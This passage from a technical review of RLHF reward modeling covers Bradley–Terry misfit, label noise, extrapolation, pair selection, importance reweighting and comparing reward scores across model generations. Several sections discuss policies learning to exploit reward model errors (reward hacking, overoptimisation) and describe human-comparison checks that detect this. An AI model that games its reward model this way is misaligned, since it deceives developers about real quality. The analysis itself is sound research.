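|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The margin is the size of the gaps between learned scores. Connectivity here measures how well the training pairs cover the differences among the test responses. Each accuracy is an average over five seeds, with a standard error of about half a point or less, so the 8-point difference between the top and bottom rows is real. It means those two reward models disagreed on at least 8 percent of the test pairs.

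The researchers explain the order by combining the two measures. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have large margins but low connectivity, because they focus on safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP has the best connectivity, but UltraFeedback has larger margins. Their explanation is plausible, but with two measures and only four datasets, some combination would explain almost any order after the fact.

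The margins are also hard to interpret. If the scores are read as log-odds, a gap of 10 would mean that raters prefer one response at odds of about 22,000 to 1. Raters rarely agree that strongly, so the reward models were probably overconfident, perhaps because each had thousands of weights but was trained on only 10,000 pairs.

The experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the responses, because the raters and prompts changed too. Crowdworkers judged the pairs in HH-RLHF, SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. If crowdworkers prefer a cautious refusal and GPT-4 rates a detailed answer higher, the two reward models will score those responses differently even if both were trained on identical pairs. Similarly, a reward model trained mostly on safety questions has to extrapolate when it scores advice about spreadsheets,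 whichever responses its raters compared.

Relabeling all the training pairs with one judge would remove the differences between raters, but the researchers relabeled only the test pairs. Removing the effect of prompts would take more work because it would require generating new responses to a shared set of prompts.

The same paper avoids both problems in its synthetic experiments, where the researchers set the true scores. One of these, described earlier, varied only the source of the rejected responses. In another, the researchers widened or narrowed the gaps between true scores and chose the source of rejected responses to maximize connectivity. Connectivity always improved, but accuracy improved only when the true gaps were large. When the gaps were small, the outcome of each comparison was nearly random, and better connectivity could not make up for that. The Bradley–Terry model held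 exactly in both experiments, so they measure the effect of limited data but not the effect of misfit.

### Choosing different pairs from the same responses

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) came much closer to isolating the effect of which answers are compared. They had 30 language models answer the prompts in UltraFeedback, then varied the rule for choosing which two answers to compare. For nearly every rule, the same large language model rated each answer on four qualities, and the answer with the higher average won. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of pairs, always starting from the same 8-billion-parameter network. They also trained a policy on each set with DPO.

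The table shows improvements over the untrained network, in points out of 100. The policy's figure is an average over four benchmarks.

| Pairs compared | Reward model on RewardBench 2 | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers at random | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| The judge's best and worst answers | +31.8 | +11.1 |
| The largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +33.9 | +12.0 |
| Two answers likely to be good (double Thompson sampling) | +22.4 | +2.3 |
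| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | +10.0 | +13.7 |

DeltaUCB's advantage over random pairs largely disappears when the experiment is repeated. Over five seeds, its average gain on RewardBench 2 was 28.2 points (standard deviation 1.1), almost the same as the single result for random pairs. The 33.9 in the table is about five standard deviations above that average, too far for the seed alone to explain. It may partly reflect choosing settings that happened to work well.

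Training on comparisons between two good answers probably made the reward model worse. It scored 5.4 points below a model trained on random pairs, and another rule that favors strong answers fell short by a similar amount. Melikidze and colleagues argue that comparisons between similarly good answers give a noisier training signal. But a reward model rarely trained on bad answers also has to extrapolate when a benchmark includes them, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

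The largest drop came from changing which models supplied the answers. With answers from only two Qwen models, the reward model gained 17.8 points less than with random pairs. That difference is much larger than the noise, but the experiment also replaced the judge's labels with the assumption that the larger model's answer was always better.

The preferred and rejected answers came independently from two different generators, which, as shown earlier, guarantees that the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, so misfit can't explain this drop. The reward model learned to tell two Qwen models apart, which is of limited use for judging answers from other sources. Having the judge label the same Qwen pairs would show how much of the drop comes from the labels and how much from the narrow range of answers.

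The Qwen pairs nevertheless produced the best policy in the table. Comparisons that are good for training a policy can be poor for training a reward model, so policy results are weak evidence about the reward model's scores.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

In 2024, Sun and colleagues changed the pairing in another way, by testing the cross-prompt comparisons mentioned earlier. They expected more accurate labels because answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality, so a rater is less likely to pick the worse one.

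The calculation uses a simulated rater whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the quality of answers to one prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the rater picks the better of two random answers 67.5 percent of the time. If the average quality also varies from prompt to prompt by the same amount, the variance of the gap between two answers to different prompts is twice as large, and the rater picks the better one 72.5 percent of the time.

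The experiments used six language models and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. An existing reward model supplied the true scores, and a simulated rater labeled 40,000 pairs of answers, either to the same prompt or to different prompts. The researchers then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt. The reward models trained on pairs from different prompts picked better answers.

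To find out why, the researchers had the existing reward model score ten answers to each prompt. In one version, they paired the two middle answers, which were nearly equal in quality. Training on same-prompt comparisons then often produced a reward model that was hardly useful, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. When they instead paired the best answer with the worst, the advantage of cross-prompt comparisons largely disappeared.

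This design is strong by the criteria for a clean test, because the rater, prompts, network and number of labels all stayed the same. The result suggests that label noise is the explanation, because the simulated preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and the benefit was largest where same-prompt labels were closest to random.

Comparisons by human raters may not produce the same benefit. The simulation assumes that comparing a poem with tax advice is no harder than comparing two poems with the same difference in quality. It also treats the existing reward model's scores as comparable across prompts. If that model was trained only on same-prompt pairs, as most are, some of the cross-prompt labels would reflect the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

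### Reweighting the same comparisons

A developer can also change the effective comparison frequencies without collecting new data, by giving some pairs more weight in training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this method to keep a reward model suited to the policy as it changes during training.

An initial policy $\pi_1$ writes the responses that raters compare, and reinforcement learning then turns it into a series of later policies $\pi_i$. Let $L_{\pi}(r)$ be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward function $r$ on pairs that policy π writes. Let $r_1$ be the function with the lowest loss for $\pi_1$, and $r_i$ the one with the lowest loss for $\pi_i$, among all the functions that the network can represent. By definition,

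$$L_{\pi_i}(r_1) \ge L_{\pi_i}(r_i).$$

With unlimited data, standard training finds $r_1$, but the later policy needs $r_i$. The two generally differ, as in the theorem by Munos and colleagues. Here, though, the misfit arises because the network cannot represent the raters' true reward, not because of the raters' preferences.

To find $r_i$ from the old pairs, Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss for each pair by an importance weight:

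$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w|x)\,\pi_i(y_l|x)}{\pi_1(y_w|x)\,\pi_1(y_l|x)}.$$

The weight is how much more likely the later policy is than the earlier one to write both responses. It doesn't depend on the raters' preferences, because raters would judge the same pair the same way whichever policy wrote it.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the best fit put A above B when the policy produced A 80 percent of the time and the other two 10 percent each, but B above A when it produced C 80 percent of the time and the other two 10 percent each. Weighting A–B pairs by 1/8, A–C pairs by 1 and B–C pairs by 8 gives the first pool of comparisons the same proportions as the second. With enough data, this reweighting would reverse the order of A and B without any new labels.

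As with leaderboard votes, reweighting can't make up for missing comparisons. A language model gives every response some probability, but a response with a one-in-a-billion probability will almost never appear in a dataset of normal size.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained small language models to summarize Reddit posts. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, labeling the response it scored higher in each of about 278,000 pairs as the preferred one. They later used the same model to measure how often the policy's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries. Because the gold model ranks all responses consistently, the preferences contain no cycles or disagreements, so any misfit must come from the smaller network's inability to reproduce the gold model's preferences.

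For Pythia 1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, the average win rate over three seeds was 62.9 percent with standard training. It rose to 71.4 percent when the researchers corrected the reward model once during training, and to 73.6 percent when they did so twice. In single runs on the same task, three other models improved by 9 to 28 points. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both rater and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

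### How much the weights contributed

These gains don't all come from reweighting, because the method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Standard training measures the distance from $\pi_1$ throughout. Ackermann and colleagues instead measured it from the most recent policy each time they retrained the reward model, which lets the policy move further overall. They tested the parts of the method separately, with one seed.

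| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with the optimizer and value network reset | 60.0% |
| Standard, with the penalty's reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, one correction | 68.6% |
| Full method, two corrections | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, or about two-thirds. Reweighting could explain at most the other 4.2 points in this run, and those may include other effects. The full method also replaces the reward model partway through training, and the new model may not share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit in the old one. Retraining the reward model on the same pairs with equal weights, moving the reference, and comparing the result with the full method would separate these effects. Chance also affects these figures, since the win rate for standard training had a standard deviation of 2.7 points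 over the three seeds in the main experiment.

The weights themselves were almost flat. Exact importance weights are impractical for text because they multiply a ratio for every token. If two summaries have 50 tokens each and every token has become 5 percent more likely, the pair's weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. If every token has become 5 percent less likely, the weight is 0.006. A few pairs would dominate the training. The researchers therefore used

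$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001},$$

which turns 131 into 1.002 and 0.006 into 0.995. Even a pair that had become a billion times less likely would keep 98 percent of its full weight. Unless the policy had changed enormously, a reward model trained with these weights would solve nearly the same problem as one trained without them.

Stronger weights did not give consistently better results. Without the 0.9 and 0.1 terms, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 led to win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for standard training. The lack of a trend suggests that something other than the weights produced most of the gain. It doesn't show that misfit was unimportant, because stronger weights correct more of the misfit but also add noise, which could offset the benefit.

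The best evidence for the argument itself comes from a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane and the true reward has many peaks and valleys. The reward model had only four hidden units, far too few to represent that surface. The first reward model was accurate near the initial policy but became less accurate as the policy moved away, and the true reward started to decline. Reweighting with the full weights made the reward model accurate near the new policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible.

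### Separating noise, misfit and extrapolation

None of these experiments measured how much misfit changes the scores of a realistic reward model. Noise clearly matters, since it explains the benefit of cross-prompt comparisons and is as large as many of the differences between rules for choosing pairs. Extrapolation probably contributes to the largest differences, which are between whole datasets and between sources of responses, but raters and labels also changed in those experiments. Misfit clearly changed the results only where researchers built it in, as in the toy problem and the "Describe Paris" study. In the summarization experiment, correcting for misfit explains at most a third of the gain, and possibly none.

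Extrapolation is especially hard to isolate because a change of responses can magnify errors of any origin. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error on a policy's responses using the reward model's error on its training distribution and a coverage coefficient, which grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. In the simplest form of such a bound, the average error is at most

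$$\sqrt{C}\times\text{(typical training error)},$$

where $C$ is the average over the training distribution of the squared ratio between the policy's probability and the training probability. Suppose the typical error is 0.2, and a new policy writes only responses that made up 1 percent of the training distribution. Then $C$ is 100, and the average error could be as high as 2.0. That original error of 0.2 could be noise or misfit. For responses outside the training distribution, the bound gives no guarantee at all.

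The three causes respond differently to changes in the experiment. The table shows what should happen to the difference between two pools' score gaps.

| Change to the experiment | Part due to noise | Part due to misfit | Part due to extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect many more comparisons from each pool | Shrinks | Stays | Mostly stays |
| Score only responses that are common in both pools | Mostly stays | Stays | Shrinks |
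| Reweight one pool to match the other's comparison frequencies | Usually grows | Shrinks | Mostly stays |

Misfit is therefore the likely cause if reward models trained on two pools give different score gaps between responses that are common in both, and if this difference is larger than the variation between seeds, persists as the data grow, and disappears with reweighting. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a simulated rater whose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the difference disappeared, the misfit would come from the raters' preferences; otherwise, it would come from the network.

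Reweighting is the most direct of these tests, because the responses, labels, prompts and network can all stay the same. It works best with short responses, because their exact weights are less extreme. It also needs a control, because unequal weights add noise. If a tenth of 10,000 pairs have ten times the weight of the rest, the fit is roughly as noisy as one with 3,300 equally weighted pairs. An unweighted reward model trained on a random third of the pairs would show how much the scores change from that loss of data alone.

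## Whether reward scores can be compared across model generations

The comparison pool changes whenever developers train a new policy and ask raters to compare its responses. After five rounds, a team may have five policies and five reward models. Suppose the first policy's responses had an average reward of 0.9 and the fifth policy's have an average of 2.4. Whether this is an improvement depends first on whether the team scored both policies with the same reward model or scored each with the reward model from its own generation.

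### An old reward model scoring a new policy

If the team keeps the old reward model, each response keeps its score, because the network hasn't changed. But the old and new policies have to answer the same prompts. Otherwise the average score could rise just because the new prompts happen to have higher arbitrary constants in their scores.

The scores may still become less accurate, because the new policy writes responses that were rare in the old pool, and the reward model may rank two of them in the wrong order. The win rate that corresponds to a given score gap can also change. A one-unit gap that corresponded to a 73 percent win rate among the old responses might correspond to only 60 percent among the new ones.

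Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and their scores were closer together. New comparisons directly fix only the shortage of good responses in the data.

### A new reward model trained on a new pool

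A new reward model can have a different zero point and unit, and it can rank responses differently. The zero point usually shifts with the average quality of the response pool, which can break any rule that relies on a fixed cutoff. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. Training used the safety score for risky prompts and for any response with a safety score below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is −1.73 in log-odds. If a retrained safety model scored every response one unit higher in log-odds, a response at the old cutoff would score 0.32 and pass, even though the ranking of the responses would be the same.

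The unit of a reward score depends on how consistently raters choose. Clearer instructions can make raters agree more often, which widens the gaps between scores without changing their order. The unit also depends on the loss function. Meta's developers subtracted a margin from the score gap in the loss, and used a larger margin when the rater called one response significantly better. If raters split 73 to 27 on a pair of responses, the ordinary loss gives a gap of 1. With a margin of 1 on every vote, the best-fitting gap is about 1.65. A developer who changes the margins from one model generation to the next therefore changes the unit.

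Two reward models can rank the same responses differently because of misfit, extrapolation or noise. Rescaling the scores cannot remove this difference, because it leaves each model's ranking unchanged.

### Three explanations for a rising average reward

A higher average reward can mean that the responses improved, that the scale shifted, or that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors. To help tell these apart, the team can use the new reward model to score the old policy's responses to the same prompts, and ask raters to compare the two policies' responses.

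| Explanation | Old policy's responses, scored by the new reward model | Raters' comparisons of the two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Better responses | Lower than the new policy's | The new policy wins about as often as the scores imply |
| Shifted scale | About as high as the new policy's | Each policy wins about half the time |
| Exploited errors | Lower than the new policy's | The new policy wins less often than the scores imply |

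Suppose the new reward model gives the first policy's responses an average of 0.9, so the scale hasn't shifted. If the fifth policy scores 1.5 higher on every prompt, it should win 82 percent of comparisons. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the team could easily distinguish this from an even split.

The win rate has to be predicted prompt by prompt, since the same average lead can imply different win rates. If the fifth policy leads by 4 on half of the prompts and trails by 1 on the other half, its average lead is still 1.5, but it should win only 63 percent of comparisons. A team that predicted 82 percent from the average lead would wrongly suspect exploitation.

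The comparisons have to be new, because the reward model has already fitted the old ones. The team also needs comparisons between the new policy's own responses, because a reward model may correctly favor the new policy over the old one and still be unable to rank the new policy's responses. Such a model would be of little use for the next round of training.

Scoring the responses with a second reward model is cheaper than asking raters, but the two models may share the same errors. Raters make errors too. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A high win rate shows that raters prefer the new responses, which may not be better.

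### How Anthropic and Meta refreshed their data

Anthropic's researchers addressed the shortage of good responses by collecting comparisons of responses from improved policies, which they updated about once a week for five weeks. Each time, they trained new reward models on the old and new comparisons together, then used these models to train new policies. They also had raters compare responses from several policies at once, partly because training had made each policy's responses less varied.

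Bai and colleagues used their final reward model to score responses from all three stages of the project: the original model, a version that picked the best of several drafts, and the weekly policies. The scores rose from stage to stage, and because one reward model produced them all, a shift in the zero point can't explain the rise. But the reward model was least accurate on the newest responses, even though its training data included similar ones. It scored the preferred response higher in 74 percent of held-out pairs from the first stage, 70 percent from the second and 67 percent from the third.

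The researchers also tested whether the fresh data helped by training one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another with the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. But the Elo gains measured from crowdworkers' votes during training did not match the reward models' predictions, and the change in the policy's responses explained a significant part of the difference.

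Ratings based directly on human votes can also shift between model generations. The Elo ratings of Anthropic's early models were closer together in this project than those of similar models in an earlier one. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but add that the crowdworkers may have changed, or may have come to expect more after mostly using better models.

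Meta's developers collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of their chat model, Llama 2-Chat. They warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without data from the latest chat model. In each round, they first used the latest reward models' scores to choose among candidates, then checked the major versions with human evaluations.

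They added two safeguards. First, they trained a more general reward model on public datasets to check whether the policy was improving only by the main reward models' standards. They had not seen this happen. Second, they included responses from both the new policy and the previous one in the next round of comparisons. This tested the new policy against the old one without a separate round of annotation, and linked the two generations' response pools through direct comparisons.

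Meta expected its reward models to favor Llama 2-Chat, so it also used GPT-4 to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. GPT-4 gave Llama 2-Chat a smaller lead than the reward models did, but still preferred the latest version more than 60 percent of the time.

### Four rounds of training in a simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated repeated training with a fixed standard of quality by replacing the raters with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model picked the better one, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

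The experiments varied how each round used the results of earlier rounds. A new reward model could learn from the latest comparisons, from all comparisons so far, or from 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from every round so far. The policy could be trained with the latest reward model, with the mean or minimum of all the reward models' scores, or with a single reward model made by averaging their weights. It could start from the original fine-tuned model, from the previous policy, or from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's own starting point.

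| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds | Highest gold scores |
| | Latest round only | Much better than a single round, but below all rounds |
| | Equal sample of all rounds | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| Reward models | Latest, mean or averaged weights | All similar with 70 million parameters |
| | Mean or minimum, with 160 million parameters | Close to training on all comparisons by round four |
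| Starting policy | Original model | Most reliable |
| | Previous policy | Average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |
| | Blend | Steady improvement, but no recovery in the worst runs |

In the first round, gold scores collapsed below zero once the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, every way of combining the comparisons kept the gold score positive at large divergences, as long as the policy restarted from the original model. The advantage of using all comparisons was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, although most methods gained little after the third, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth.

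Using all comparisons meant training on 4,000 pairs in the fourth round instead of 1,000, so the benefit may come from the amount of data rather than the mix of policies. The equal sample separates these effects because it covers every round with only 1,000 pairs. Training on it worked only slightly better than training on the latest round alone, which suggests that quantity mattered more. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) used the same choices that worked best here, retraining a preference model on all past data and restarting the policy from the initial model in each of three rounds.

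Restarting the policy each round helps because a policy that has learned to exploit one reward model has trouble unlearning that behavior, even when the next reward model is better. However, each restart discards the previous policy's progress.

To compare reward models with the gold standard, Wolf and colleagues rescaled each set of scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which removes any difference in zero point or unit. They then measured the difference between the two score distributions. This can detect unusually high scores that averages would hide, but it doesn't check whether the same responses get the high scores. If one reward model scored three responses −1, 0 and 1 and another scored them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions would be identical even though the rankings were opposite.

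The researchers also consider whether repeated retraining would eventually stop changing the reward model. They call a reward model performatively stable if training a policy against it, collecting comparisons of that policy's responses and retraining on them would produce the same reward model. Once training reached such a model, scores would be comparable across later generations. A known theorem guarantees convergence to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition, so developers can't count on convergence.

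### Aligning two reward models with anchors

An anchor is a response that a developer keeps and scores with every new reward model. Suppose three anchors for one prompt scored 0, 1 and 2 with the old reward model and score −1, 1 and 3 with the new one. Every new score is twice the old score minus 1, so

$$r_{\text{old}} = \frac{r_{\text{new}}+1}{2}.$$

A new response that scores 2 with the new reward model would score 1.5 on the old scale.

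The conversion aligns the scores but hides a difference in the win rates they imply. The old reward model implies that raters would choose the second anchor over the first 73 percent of the time, and the new one implies 88 percent. If the raters and instructions haven't changed, at least one of the models is wrong, and new votes comparing the two anchors would show which.

Now suppose the new scores are −1, 3 and 1. The second and third anchors have switched order, so no conversion that preserves order can work. A developer who fitted a least-squares line anyway would get $r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}}$, which wrongly suggests that no conversion is needed. The developer would see the problem only by checking the line's errors, which are 1, 2 and 1 units.

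With only two anchors, the developer wouldn't have noticed the problem, because a straight line can always connect two pairs of scores. Checking a linear conversion takes at least three anchors, and preferably many more. The developer should also train the new reward model twice with different seeds, since retraining alone can reorder some responses. If the second and third anchors switch places in only one of the two runs, noise may be the cause.

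Each prompt has its own additive constant, so fixing the zero point takes at least one anchor per prompt. Estimating the unit takes more anchors, but they can be pooled across prompts if the unit is the same for every prompt.

The anchors should also cover the range of quality that the developer wants to measure. If they all come from the first policy and score between 0 and 2, they provide no evidence about whether a linear conversion still works at a score of 5. Adding responses from each new generation would help, as long as the developer keeps the earlier anchors.

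Even a perfect conversion can't restore a ranking that has changed, or show which of two rankings is right. It also can't detect that a new policy is exploiting a reward model's errors, because the anchors are ordinary responses on which both reward models may agree. If the raters have changed along with the pool, the anchors' scores don't show which change mattered. Fresh comparisons or an outside measure of quality, like the computer analysis used in chess, can settle these questions.

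### Correcting reward scores with Arena ratings

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use whole language models as anchors and Arena's human votes as the outside measure. They found that popular reward models overrate some language models, notably ones trained on preferences. One was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small open model that Arena rated 57 points below GPT-4o-mini. At that gap, Gemma should win about 42 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, but by the scores of the reward model Skywork it would win about 79 percent.

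CHARM adds a constant Δ to all of the overrated policy's scores. It chooses Δ so that the average predicted win rate over $N$ prompts matches the one from Arena:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\bigl(s_i^{O}+\Delta-s_i^{R}\bigr) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}}.$$

Here $O$ is the overrated policy and $R$ is the reference policy. The researchers then use the corrected scores to choose the better response in each pair, and train the reward model further on those choices. Skywork's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 69.9 to 71.5 percent. Further training on the same pairs without the correction raised it only to 70.0 percent.

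Arena's ratings keep changing, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the correction with ratings from a later date. GPT-4o-mini's rating had risen by 43 points and Gemma's by 62, but accuracy on RM-Bench was almost the same, at 71.4 percent. Accuracy on the benchmark's chat questions was 72.5 percent, down from 73.9.

CHARM uses only the difference between the two ratings, so an increase that both models share cancels out. Here the difference also shrank, from 57 to 38 points, but this raised Gemma's expected win rate only from 42 to 45 percent, which is small compared with the original error of 37 percentage points. If the reward model had overrated Gemma by only 3 percentage points, the same change in the ratings could have eliminated the correction.

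Training directly on human votes worked much worse. When the researchers trained Skywork on about 55,000 Arena votes, its RM-Bench accuracy fell to 60.4 percent, and it still overrated Gemma. They note that vote datasets contain few comparisons with small research models like Gemma, while a model's rating combines evidence from matches against many opponents.

A single constant per policy is a crude correction, because the error varies with the kind of question. The researchers measure the error as the gap between the predicted and expected win rates, divided by the larger of the expected win and loss rates. The error was 0.32 for math and 0.89 for factual questions. Using a separate constant for each of six categories raised RM-Bench accuracy to 72.3 percent.

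A constant can't correct the order of a policy's own responses to a prompt, although the extra training may change that order. A developer also needs a rating for the policy, which a policy still in training doesn't have. The result depends on Arena's pool too, including which models it has retired.

### Adapting a reward model without new labels

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to make a reward model work on new kinds of text without collecting new preferences. Their method, DIAL, needs labeled pairs from the old source and unlabeled text from the new one. One part of the network learns to identify a text's source from its embedding. The rest learns to predict the labeled preferences while producing embeddings that don't reveal the source.

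The approach rests on a bound. If one true reward applies to both sources, then

$$\text{error on new text} \le \text{error on old text} + \frac{K}{2}\,W,$$

where $W$ is the distance between the two sets of texts and $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change from one text to a similar one. Reducing $W$ therefore reduces the worst possible error.

The tests covered four kinds of change. Accuracy rose from 62.1 to 66.1 percent when the reward model moved from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1 to 70.3 percent when it moved from polished to noisy text. In a third test, with only ten labeled examples, accuracy rose from 84.5 to 92.0 percent. In the fourth, a reward model trained on short arguments scored long student essays, and its rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56. A simpler method did just as well on the essays, and training on labeled essays gave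 a correlation of 0.86.

None of these tests used responses from a newer policy. Those responses may be better than the old policy's, and DIAL could erase the improvement that a developer wants to measure. DIAL computes the reward directly from the embeddings, so if it made the two policies' embeddings indistinguishable, both policies would have the same average reward. It might still help to rank the new policy's responses against one another.

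### Reward models and policies with different origins

A new generation often starts from a different base model, which can matter even if the comparisons stay the same. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, by reinforcement learning. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses. The table leaves out three reward models that did badly on the benchmark. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable.

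| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Picking the best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The policy scored 54.1 before this training. The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking responses, but they barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. The result held with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but it rests on only three reward models, all built on the same network.

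A change of base model could bias a comparison between generations. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. They converted the scores for each prompt to ranks because raw rewards aren't comparable across reward models. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. If a team builds its new policy and its new reward model on the same new base, the reward model may score the new policy higher just because they share that base. The team could detect this bias by asking raters to compare the old and new policies, but not by scoring both with the new reward model.

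### Which reward errors affect training

Reward models can disagree from one generation to the next without making the policies worse. The zero point of the scores doesn't affect training, and Meta's developers also rescaled their rewards before using them, which largely removed changes in the scores' unit. Even errors in how a reward model ranks responses can be harmless. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied which of these errors matter when a policy learns by policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning that makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

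In the simplest version of their model, responses have no features in common. The log-probability of response $y$, apart from a constant that all responses share, then changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the response and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. Two kinds of error therefore have little effect. If a bad response already scores below average, scoring it lower or slightly higher makes little difference. If the policy almost never writes a response, its score hardly matters.

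Some reward model errors speed up learning. Suppose the policy writes the best response 1 percent of the time and a mediocre one 20 percent of the time. Their rewards are 1 and 0.8, and every other response has a reward of −1, so the average reward is −0.62. Each response's rate is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best one, so the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, only the best response is above average, and the policy moves straight toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

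The same mechanism makes other errors harmful. A reward model that gives a bad but common response a middling score can delay learning for a long time, even if the best response still has the highest score.

These proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact knowledge of the average reward. To test the idea on real language models, the researchers trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. They changed the usual accuracy measure so that it ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. The changed measure usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that improvement was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative, so developers still can't reliably use such a measure to tell which reward model will train a policy best.

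The theory justifies tolerating some instability in scores used for training, but not in scores used for measurement. Scoring a mediocre response −1 instead of 0.8 may help the policy learn, but using that score to judge progress would badly underestimate the response. An error that is harmless in one generation can become harmful in the next. If the first policy writes an overrated response once in a million attempts, the error has almost no effect. If a later policy, perhaps built on a different base model, writes it 5 percent of the time, the same error can affect the whole round of training.
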